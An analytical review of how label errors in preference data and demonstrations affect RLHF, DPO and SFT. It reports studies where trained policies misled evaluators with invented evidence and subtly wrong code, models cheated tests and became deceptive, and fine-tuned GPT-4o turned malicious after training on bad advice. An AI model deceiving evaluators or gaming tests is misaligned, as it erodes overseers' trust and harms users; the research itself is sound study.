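| Dataset | Who labeled it | Examples | Flagged as possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 97,816 | 6.09% |
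| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The detector measures how well each label fits a pattern learned from the data, so these percentages don't show how often experts would call a label wrong. It cannot distinguish an unusual label that is a slip from one that is the sincere choice of someone in the minority, and it tends to miss errors that most annotators share. If the second team in the example above had labeled a dataset, a detector might have flagged none of its labels.

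How the team prepared the data may also have raised the figure for HH-RLHF. Its 321,600 examples are exactly twice the number of training pairs (160,800), so the researchers probably labeled every preferred answer good and every rejected answer bad. But a rejected answer can be good and still be worse than the preferred one, so the detector might flag its "bad" label even though the annotator made no mistake.

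The 38.97% estimate is also hard to reconcile with random errors. If 39% of the test labels were wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would match only 61% of them. In *Learning Where It Matters*, ordinary DPO trained on the original labels matched 63.3%. Either the estimate is too high, or the annotators' errors follow a pattern that let the model predict some of them.

SelectiveRM uses such an estimate to decide how much of the data to ignore. It first converts every prompt and answer into a list of numbers $z$ that represents its meaning. It then looks for the cheapest way to match the labeled examples with the reward model's own predictions, where matching example $i$ with the prediction for example $j$ costs

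$$C_{ij} = \|z_i - z_j\|^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat{r}_j).$$

The first term is small when the two texts are similar, and the second is small when the label $r_i$ agrees with the prediction $\hat{r}_j$. If the detector flagged 20% of the data, the method matches only the other 80% and trains the reward model on that part. A label that contradicts the predictions for similar answers has no match that makes both terms small, so the method usually leaves it out.

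This method works well against isolated mistakes. But suppose ten similar medical answers recommend the same wrong dose, and nine annotators marked them as good while one noticed the mistake. The method is then most likely to remove the correct label. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes clean labels are more consistent than noisy ones, and that this may fail when errors look like a regular pattern.

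The SelectiveRM experiments flipped labels at fixed rates that depended only on whether the label was good or bad, so they don't test mistakes that depend on anything else. At a 20% flip rate, SelectiveRM reduced mean squared error by about a quarter on HelpSteer (0.083 to 0.063) and by more than a third on PKU-SafeRLHF (0.089 to 0.057). The best rival results were 0.066 and 0.062. The researchers also treated the three datasets with few flagged labels as ground truth, so an error common to the training and test labels would count as correct.

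### Does the kind of noise matter?

Gao and colleagues found that their three kinds of noise, one uniform and two concentrated on pairs with close scores, did about the same harm at the same rate. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) found larger differences between kinds of noise, but in simulated robots rather than language models. The reward model learned from comparisons between short stretches of movement. A program that knew the true rewards labeled the comparisons, and the researchers flipped 10 to 40% of the labels according to different rules. They trained the robots with RIME, a method designed to detect and correct random flips.

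The table shows the average reward over five training runs when 30% of the labels were wrong. Higher is better.

| Which labels the researchers flipped | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Similar movements, as judged by a neural network | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Movements with very different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
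| Movements with close predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements with close predicted rewards | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| The same, with similarity judged by a neural network | 267 | 433 | 150 |
| Different joint forces and close predicted rewards | 338 | 403 | 130 |

Rule-based flips led to lower rewards than random ones in 16 of the 21 comparisons, including all those for HalfCheetah and Quadruped. For Walker, most rules did less harm than random flips. Individual runs varied a lot, so many of these differences are uncertain, but HalfCheetah's drop from 473 to 182 is too large to be due to chance. Errors chosen to cause damage generally do more harm than random errors at the same rate.

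Flipping labels on pairs with close predicted rewards resembles two of the kinds of noise that Gao and colleagues used, yet it was among the most harmful for HalfCheetah. One difference is that Gao and colleagues always left the better answer at least as likely to win as the worse one, even when the two scores were nearly equal. Li and colleagues reversed the label on every pair whose predicted rewards differed by less than a threshold. A reward model can average out labels that are close to coin tosses, but labels that are always wrong train it to prefer the worse option. The threshold also relied on the reward model's own predictions, which can be close when the true rewards are far apart.

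Gao and colleagues therefore did not test the kind of error that the second team makes. Their noise did not favor a feature such as length or a confident tone, and it did not make the wrong label more likely than the right one on any group of pairs. *Learning Where It Matters* tested flips that depended on length, which are closer to such errors, and found that they did more harm than random flips.

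A filter built for random errors may also do little against patterned ones. Li and colleagues compared RIME with three methods with no protection against wrong labels. RIME was not the best of the four in 94% of the settings for HalfCheetah, 63% for Walker and 56% for Quadruped.

Errors with a pattern can also do less harm than random ones. In another test, the researchers had vision-language models of different sizes judge pairs of images from a task where a cart balances a pole. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was wrong on 45.8% of the pairs, but mostly on images that looked alike. Training with its labels gave a score of −201, compared with −2,237 for random flips at the same rate (closer to zero is better). The 32-billion-parameter model was wrong on only 7% of pairs, but its labels did worse than random flips, scoring −158 against −22. The larger models had only one training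 run each, so the second comparison is weak.

### Finding suspected errors in HH-RLHF

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for errors in real human labels. They trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF data, shuffled differently for each model. They defined a pair's preference strength as the score of the answer the annotator preferred minus the score of the rejected one, averaged over the ten models. A negative value means that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they were trained on the annotator's label.

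About a quarter of the pairs had a negative preference strength. In one pair with a strength near zero, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The preferred answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one asks what kind of program they want. Neither choice is clearly a mistake. At the other extreme, one answer declines to give out a singer's home address and the other provides it.

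As a check, the researchers asked GPT-4 to label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original labels on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest preference strength, 54.4% of those with a strength near zero, and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

They then divided the training data into ten equal groups by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each:

- The two weakest groups produced reward models that did worse than a coin toss on the validation set.
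- The next two produced models with an accuracy of about 50%.
- The other six trained useful models, although the very strongest group was not the best.

When Wang and colleagues flipped all the labels in the two weakest groups and retrained, accuracy improved. The original labels still held usable information about preferences, but it was reversed.

The apparent errors in a fifth of HH-RLHF could be random slips rather than systematic mistakes. The ten models learn what most labels favor, and the researchers then pick out the labels that contradict the models. A reward model trained on those labels will learn the reverse of what most labels favor, whether the annotators were careless, misunderstood the task or held an unpopular view. If they held an unpopular view, flipping a label replaces a sincere preference with its opposite. GPT-4's agreement with the models doesn't show which explanation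 is right, since GPT-4 could share their preferences.

The validation results are more informative about the kind of error. On the original validation labels, the reward model trained without correction outperformed the ones trained on corrected labels, at least until it began to overfit. On labels from GPT-4, the corrected models were steadier and did better overall. If the suspected errors had been purely random, correcting them should have helped on the original labels too. The uncorrected model had apparently learned something that the annotators repeated in the validation set. This could be a shared mistake, or a real preference that GPT-4 doesn't have.

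Wang and colleagues regard it as overfitting to noise. In support of this view, GPT-4 Turbo rated the policies trained with the corrected reward models as clearly safer on harmful prompts, though the improvement on ordinary requests for help was smaller.

### Errors that a stronger model can copy

Researchers can study patterned errors more cleanly by replacing the annotator with a weak language model, because they know the right answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much weaker ones. The strong models usually became more accurate than their weak supervisors, but were still much less accurate than when trained on correct labels. Reward modeling was among the tasks where they gained least.

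One experiment compared systematic errors with random ones at the same error rate. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal representation of science questions. A weak supervisor could use only part of that representation, while a student trained on the supervisor's labels could use all of it and so could reproduce every mistake the supervisor made. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with random flips at the same rate, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

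They also trained full language models on several sets of labels with identical error rates. In one set the errors came from a weak model, and in another they were random. In others they fell on the longest prompts, the shortest prompts or the questions where the strong model was least confident. The results varied widely depending on where the errors fell. With random errors, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. With a weak model's errors, it often improved at first and then declined as the strong model began to reproduce them. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, this happened much faster.

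*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and experiments, and recommends against training the strong model for too long. But stopping early helps only if the model learns the truth before the errors. A preference for long answers is such a simple pattern that a reward model could easily learn it first.

Burns and colleagues made the weak model's labels as easy as possible to copy by stating them in the prompts. Ordinary training then closed 0.2% of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the strong model's potential accuracy, compared with about 20% on the original tasks.

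This matters for human labels because language models learn from human writing and may predict human mistakes well. In the main experiments, the strongest students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, who could be much easier for a very capable model to imitate. If so, a more capable model would resist random flips better but could copy more of the patterned errors humans make.

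### Wrong answers that look right

Annotators who lack the knowledge or time to check an answer have to judge it by its appearance, so they make the same kind of errors as the second team. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how such errors change when a policy is trained to win human approval. In one task, the policy answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other task, students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

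The researchers used PPO with two different reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's judgments of answers to such questions and the other on general votes about chatbots. For programs, they rewarded passing two simple tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| | Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 6.0 points |
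| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The evaluators approved more answers after training, although the policies were barely more accurate. On questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after training with the task-specific reward. The trained policies selected or invented supporting evidence and made arguments with subtle flaws. Their programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

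Random carelessness can't produce an error rate of 58.5%, because a person who ignores the answer and tosses a coin is wrong only half the time. Asking more evaluators under the same conditions would probably make the majority verdict less accurate on many of these questions.

The conditions were demanding, and both policies started from older models with about 7 billion parameters. Annotators with more time or relevant expertise would surely catch more of the errors. Still, Wen and colleagues tested the evaluators' skills beforehand and paid them extra for correct decisions, so indifference is unlikely to explain the errors they missed.

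Flip experiments can't reproduce this effect because researchers fix the noise rate before training starts. A developer who collects new labels on each version of a policy may get a higher error rate every time, even if the same annotators work just as hard. Wen and colleagues did not train another policy on the evaluators' verdicts, so their results don't show how quickly the errors would build up.

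None of the studies described here directly compared people's mistakes with random flips, though Burns and colleagues made the comparison with a weak model as the annotator. To make it with people, researchers could have experts check a large set of annotators' choices, then train one model on the annotators' labels and another on the experts' labels, with as many flipped at random as the annotators got wrong. If the first model turned out worse, the difference would measure how much flip experiments underestimate the harm of real mistakes.

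## Do errors in demonstrations do the same harm?

A wrong demonstration gives the model a false answer to copy, whereas a flipped preference label puts two existing answers in the wrong order. SFT raises the probability of every token the annotator wrote, so if a demonstration confidently states a wrong dose, the model learns both the dose and the confident tone. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open language models, describes a common setup that computes the loss on every token of the answer and none of the prompt.

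SFT also shows the model no examples of what to avoid. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), SFT on 6,615 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers raised the accuracy of the open model Mistral-7B from 60% to 66%. The correct answers became more likely, but didn't pull clearly ahead of the most likely wrong ones. Training that also used wrong answers as negative examples produced a clearer gap. Correct demonstrations can therefore outnumber a wrong one without showing the model that it is wrong.

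### One question, answered wrongly one time in five

Suppose a dataset contains many versions of the question "When did the Second World War end?" Annotators wrote 1945 in 80% of the demonstrations and 1946 in the other 20%, chosen at random. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives 1945 a probability of 80% and 1946 a probability of 20%. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026) uses the same two-answer setup, in which a share $\epsilon$ of the targets is wrong and the distribution to fit is $(1-\epsilon, \epsilon)$.

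How often a user sees the wrong year then depends on how the model picks its words. If it samples from its probabilities, it says 1946 in 20% of replies. If it always picks the likeliest answer, it never does. Most chatbots can also run in between, at a sampling temperature $\tau$ below 1, which raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{\epsilon^{1/\tau}}{\epsilon^{1/\tau} + (1-\epsilon)^{1/\tau}}.$$

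| Wrong demonstrations | $\tau = 1$ | $\tau = 0.7$ | $\tau = 0.5$ | Always the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 23% | 16% | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 36% | 31% | 0% |

This is the earlier formula for DPO with flipped labels, except that $\tau$ replaces $\beta$. In that idealized case, DPO with $\beta = 0.5$ and 20% flips also gave the wrong answer 6% of the time, but at an ordinary temperature of 1. Preference training with a small $\beta$ suppresses a minority error by itself, whereas a model trained with SFT reproduces the error unless it is sampled at a lower temperature.

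A low temperature helps only if the errors are spread randomly across many similar prompts. On a topic where most annotators make the same mistake, the wrong answer is the most likely one, and the model tends to give it at any temperature.

A model's prior knowledge gives it only limited protection against errors in demonstrations. *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* estimates that the training time needed to learn a wrong answer under the ordinary logarithmic loss grows roughly as $\log(1/p_0)/\epsilon$, where $p_0$ is the model's initial probability of that answer. An answer that began at 0.01% therefore takes only about twice as long to learn as one that began at 1%. The paper also studies a family of losses that make the model commit more slowly, and halfway along that family the less likely answer would take about ten times as long.

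### How many demonstrations, and from whom?

The best-known evidence on the quality of demonstrations is *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on only 1,000 demonstrations. They took 400 from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 answers themselves. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They found the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts and Bard's on 58%, and tended to prefer them to those of Alpaca 65B, a model of the same size trained on 52,000 automatically produced examples.

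The comparison with Alpaca sets a small human-written dataset against a large machine-made one, so it can't separate the effect of who wrote the answers from the effect of how carefully they were selected. A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of selection. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers with and without their quality filters, and GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the results for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The filtered data led to a score half a point higher. But besides requiring a top-rated answer, the filters removed short answers, answers in the first person and answers that mentioned other answers, so the improvement may come more from length and style than from accuracy.

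Using up to 16 times as much filtered data brought no further gain. Zhou and colleagues explain this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and fine-tuning only teaches it which style and format to use. In support, they report that adding 30 example conversations to the original 1,000 demonstrations raised the share of excellent replies in longer dialogues from 45% to 76%. If so few good examples can change a model this much, a few bad ones might too, although the paper didn't test that.

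Meta reached a similar conclusion about quantity when it trained Llama 2. Its team got notably better results after replacing millions of third-party examples with fewer from its own vendors, and it stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. The team also found that models could perform markedly differently depending on which annotation platform or vendor supplied the data, but *Llama 2* gives no figures for either comparison and doesn't describe how the vendors' annotators differed. When the team checked 180 examples by hand, the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with the human ones, and the team shifted its annotation effort towards preference data.

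Two studies used demonstrations by skilled writers, with opposite results. *IntelliAsk* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on human reviewers' questions about scientific papers. The model copied the reviewers' phrasing and tone, but its questions stayed shallow. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) fine-tuned models on the books of particular authors. When judging writing quality, experts preferred excerpts by trained writers to AI text 83% of the time when the models were only prompted, but 38% of the time after fine-tuning. Lay readers also preferred the fine-tuned models' text. Both results fit the idea that SFT transfers style more readily than reasoning, since style matters more to the quality of fiction than to the quality of a reviewer's question.

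Neither study had crowd workers write demonstrations for the same task, so neither measures what the writers' expertise added. A fair comparison would also have to control for wording. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned the chat model GPT-4o on human-written answers and code, and it started to produce partly incoherent replies after only 5 to 10 training steps. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the human texts in four datasets as lightly as possible. Many of the changes were barely visible, yet training on the rewritten texts caused less incoherence. Text worded unlike the model's own can apparently do damage even when its content is fine. If experts' wording differed more from the model's than crowd workers' wording did, a model trained on the experts' text might do worse despite the better content.

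### Replacing a known share of the answers

Luo, Luo and colleagues (*RobustFT*, 2024) corrupted 30, 50 or 70% of the answers in five question sets and fine-tuned three open models on the corrupted sets. The table gives the scores for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | 30% wrong | 50% wrong | 70% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 65.3 | 59.5 | 47.5 | 37.3 |
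| ARC (general knowledge) | 82.7 | 70.7 | 61.7 | 47.5 |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 72.0 | 66.4 | 36.7 | 32.8 |
| Drop (reading and arithmetic) | 87.2 | 85.3 | 78.6 | 66.4 |
| FPB (financial texts) | 75.5 | 79.7 | 58.4 | 34.9 |

The first drop on MMLU is 5.8 points, which Luo and colleagues describe as 8.9%, a relative figure. It probably understates the harm because it is measured against the untuned model, and fine-tuning on correct answers might have raised the score. When they detected and relabeled suspect answers before training, the model reached 68.2 at the same noise rate, nearly nine points above plain SFT. That score isn't a clean baseline either, because their method also drops low-confidence examples.

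The damage depended on what the model could already do. With 30% of the answers wrong, fine-tuning still raised the score of the weaker model, Llama 3.2 3B, from 39.9 to 56.2 on the financial texts and from 57.8 to 63.2 on biomedicine. Gemma 2 9B lost 12 points on ARC, from a starting score of 90. A model that knows little about a task can learn its format and some of its content from a flawed dataset, while a model that already does well has more accuracy to lose.

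*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) includes the missing baseline of models fine-tuned on unaltered data. The models are old and mostly small, with 124 million parameters in GPT-2, half a billion in Qwen2 and seven billion in Llama 2. For the sentiment task, the researchers switched positive and negative labels. For the other two tasks, they replaced the right answer or translation with one from elsewhere. Each task has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row.

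| Task | Model | No errors | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama 2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama 2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| English to French | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
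| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama 2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

With a fifth of the sentiment labels reversed, all three models scored above 90%, higher than the 80% accuracy of their training labels, as the worked example predicts for a model that mostly picks the most likely answer. With 40% reversed, correct labels were only a small majority, and Qwen2's score fell almost to chance. The larger models' translations hardly suffered, probably because the wrong translations were unrelated sentences, which gave the models thousands of different wrong targets, none nearly as likely as the right one. The same argument should apply to finding answers in a passage, but Qwen2 lost more than a quarter of its score on that task.

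The paper's individual scores are not very reliable. Llama 2 did better on sentiment with 30% of the labels reversed than with none, and on the passages it scored 22 points higher with 40% wrong than with 30%. More errors shouldn't help, so chance variation between training runs must be large. Adding typing and grammar mistakes made little difference, but these were in the prompts, so the result doesn't show that misspellings in a demonstration are harmless.

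Both experiments replaced whole answers, and most of the answers were short. A careless annotator is more likely to write 300 words of sound advice with one wrong number. SFT would then reinforce much correct content along with the mistake, so replacing the entire answer may exaggerate the harm. But random replacement may also understate the harm. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2022 study in which BERT, an earlier language model, withstood artificial label noise but did much worse with realistic errors that depended on the example.

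### When wrong answers change the model's character

Some wrong demonstrations make a model behave badly on unrelated questions, besides teaching it wrong answers. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and found that it gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, an effect they named emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted replies that showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

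Training on any of the sets of wrong advice caused this, but training on the correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than the absurdly wrong ones. This is a problem for quality control, because reviewers are also more likely to miss subtle errors.

To find out how much bad data causes misalignment, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code, 75% of the answers had to be insecure. At 5%, the misalignment score was still zero in both fields, but a pattern of activity in the model that they call the "toxic persona" was already noticeably stronger. In ordinary text, this pattern is most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. When the researchers amplified it in the original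 GPT-4o, the model gave malicious replies, and when they suppressed it in the misaligned models, such replies became rarer.

Training on bad advice may affect answers on other subjects because, during pretraining, the model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, some of whom would give harmful advice about almost anything. Strengthening one such character makes thousands of wrong answers more likely at once, so training can lower the loss on all of them with one change. Careless mistakes, such as a dropped minus sign in one answer and a confused date in another, aren't typical of any one character, so the model probably has to learn them one by one. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from the training data, makes a similar distinction in its rating instructions, between something that the model adopts and "isolated errors".

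Wang and colleagues also tested human errors directly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable code from public repositories, naturally occurring wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and a set of flawed questions and answers. These caused only slightly more misalignment than their sound counterparts, and not consistently. The toxic persona was not very active, and among models with little incoherence, fewer than 1% of replies were misaligned. Some of the replies counted as misaligned were merely odd. When asked how to keep a neighbor off the lawn, a model trained on harmless Python code suggested a polite request, then a sign, then urinating on the grass.

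This is reassuring about honest mistakes, but it rests on three datasets, none of which consists of wrong answers that hired annotators wrote to users' prompts. The flaws in the third were mostly things like references to a missing graph, rather than wrong answers. The researchers don't rule out that other human data could cause the real effect. Annotators who deliberately sabotaged their work, or who copied answers from a model instructed to mislead, would produce data much closer to the synthetic sets.

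Smaller fractions are not necessarily safe. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier poisoning experiments changed models' behavior with much smaller shares of bad data. Whether a model appears misaligned also depends on the measure. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on the tests meant to check them, the model scored zero on the main misalignment measure but became more deceptive on others. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies, which in its experiments included mixing in good data, can hide the problem until a particular context triggers it. A model trained on 5% bad advice might pass a general evaluation and still behave badly when the conversation resembles that advice.

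Low rates of misalignment can also arise without any bad data. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports on models fine-tuned on harmless datasets about aesthetic and scatological preferences. By a widely used definition, 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent replies were misaligned, about the same as the 4.0% a previous study had found after training on malicious code. The definition counts a reply as misaligned if a judge model scores it above 50 out of 100 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cautions that such cutoffs are design choices, whose effects can be confused with real differences in behavior. This objection applies less to Wang and colleagues' main result, because they used a stricter grader and their models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

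### Which lessons about preferences carry over

The difference between random and patterned errors matters as much for demonstrations as for preferences. Broad misalignment can result from reinforcement learning as well as from demonstrations. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model became increasingly misaligned. Preference labels that consistently favored bad advice might have the same effect, though this experiment used a model's grades, not preference pairs.

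The 50% limit on random flips does not apply to demonstrations when their errors differ from one another. If 60% of demonstrations are wrong but divide evenly among ten wrong answers, the correct answer still has 40% and each wrong answer only 6%, so a model that picks the most likely answer can be right. If the wrong demonstrations all give the same answer, the model is wrong once they exceed 50%.

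More data also helps less when the errors are in demonstrations. A reward model can average out random flips in preference labels, but a model trained on unlimited demonstrations with 20% errors would only learn to reproduce that error rate more exactly.

A developer can't estimate the error rate of demonstrations from annotator agreement, because two annotators who write different answers may both be right. Someone has to read and judge the answers, as OpenAI's researchers did when they scored job candidates' sample demonstrations for InstructGPT.

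Most developers train on demonstrations first and preferences second, so the second stage can correct errors learned in the first. Consider again the model that gives 1946, the wrong year, in 20% of its replies. If a reward model scores the correct year one point higher, the formula for the best policy in the first section, with $\beta = 0.5$, implies that RLHF multiplies the odds of the correct answer by $e^{2}$, from 4 to about 30. The wrong year then drops to 3% of replies. But the people who compare answers may share the misconceptions of those who wrote the demonstrations. If their labels lead the reward model to score the wrong year one point higher, the same training raises it from 20% of replies to 65%.

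## What helps most: better annotators, more labels or a corrected loss?

A developer who expects errors in preference labels can hire better annotators, buy more labels from the current annotators, or keep the labels and change the training loss. The money for the first two options comes from the same budget, so it helps to know how many ordinary labels one accurate label is worth. Changing the loss costs almost nothing, but the new loss can use only the information left in the labels.

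### What a label is worth

Random errors at rate $e$ multiply the better answer's lead over 50% by $1-2e$. As shown earlier, if the two answers are similar in quality, it takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many noisy labels as clean ones to be equally certain which is better. Each noisy label therefore carries $(1-2e)^2$ times the information of a clean one. The values below are calculated, not measured.

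| Error rate | Value, in clean labels | Value, in labels with 25% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.81 | 3.24 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.16 |

A label from an expert who errs on 10% of pairs is thus worth 2.56 labels from crowd workers who err on 25%, but which is the better buy depends on the price. If a crowd label costs \$1, an expert label costs \$5 and the budget is \$10,000, the crowd workers supply the equivalent of 2,500 clean labels and the experts only 1,280. At these prices, experts become the better choice once the crowd workers' error rate exceeds about 32%.

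Making the existing annotators more careful can be cheaper than replacing them. If golden questions and bonuses reduced their error rate from 25% to 20%, that would help as much as collecting 44% more labels.

Accuracy is worth more on clear pairs. If 90% of careful annotators would choose the same answer, the expert is worth 3.6 crowd workers instead of 2.56, by the same kind of calculation.

Developers who can't afford experts often ask three crowd workers to label each pair and take the majority vote. If each worker independently mislabels 25% of pairs, the majority is still wrong on 15.6%, which makes its label worth 0.47 clean labels. Having the workers label three different pairs instead would give the equivalent of 0.75 clean labels. The vote loses information because it records a two-to-one split and a unanimous vote as the same label.

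### When more labels can't replace better ones

The formula does not work for systematic errors, which extra labels reinforce. If 58% of crowd workers prefer a long wrong answer to a short correct one, the majority vote of 25 workers is wrong about 79% of the time. An expert label costs more, but it trains the reward model to prefer the correct answer.

Scarce prompts can also be a reason to collect several labels per pair. If a hospital has only 1,000 suitable questions, for example, extra labels have to go to pairs that already have one. Keeping all the votes is still better than reducing them to a majority. Labeling each pair several times can also be the cheaper way to gain information when prompts are available but costly to write.

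In a test set, accurate labels matter more than the number of pairs, because random label errors lower a reward model's measured accuracy however large the set is. Majority votes are worth paying for here, since five crowd workers who each mislabel 25% of pairs produce a majority that is wrong on about 10%.

### Conservative and robust DPO

Developers who already have their labels can try to correct for label errors during training. The ordinary DPO loss is $\ell(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the policy's implicit reward for the labeled winner minus its implicit reward for the labeled loser. If the label is wrong, the loss should have been $\ell(-\Delta)$.

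Conservative DPO, which Mitchell, a co-author of the original DPO paper, proposed in 2023, hedges between the two. It treats every label as right with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta).$$

Conservative DPO applies the older technique of label smoothing to preferences. It keeps the policy from becoming overconfident in any single label, but it doesn't undo the flips. On average, smoothing has the same effect as flipping another share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. If 90% of clean labels favor an answer and 20% of labels are flipped, 74% of the noisy labels favor it. Plain DPO then learns a preference probability of 74%, while conservative DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ learns only 64%.

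Soft labels use the same formula but replace $1-\varepsilon$ with a separate probability for each pair. In the example with three crowd workers, a unanimous verdict is right 96% of the time and a two-to-one verdict 75% of the time, assuming every pair has a true answer. Using these probabilities as targets keeps the information that a majority vote discards. When disagreement reflects taste, the target can be the share of people who chose each answer.

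Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, changed the sign of the second term instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To see why this works, let $\Delta$ be the policy's lead for the answer that a clean label would favor. The noisy label agrees with the clean one with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reverses it with probability $\varepsilon$. The average loss is therefore

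$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-\Delta)\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-\Delta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\Delta)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

When the corrected loss is averaged over correct and reversed labels, the two terms in $\ell(-\Delta)$ cancel. This leaves $\ell(\Delta)$ multiplied by $(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2$, which equals $1-2\varepsilon$, and dividing by the loss's denominator, also $1-2\varepsilon$, gives exactly $\ell(\Delta)$. For example, with a flip rate of $\varepsilon = 20\%$ and a lead of $\Delta = 2$ points, a correct label contributes −0.54 and a reversed one 2.79. Their weighted average is 0.13, the same as the loss from a clean label. The estimate is unbiased for any policy, provided $\varepsilon$ is the true flip rate.

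Removing the bias doesn't restore the lost information. For policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on their parameters, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error in the learned parameters is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs. At a flip rate of 25%, the first factor is 2, so the same guarantee requires four times as many pairs as with clean labels. This agrees with the value of 0.25 per label in the table above, although it comes from an upper bound and not from the calculation for close pairs.

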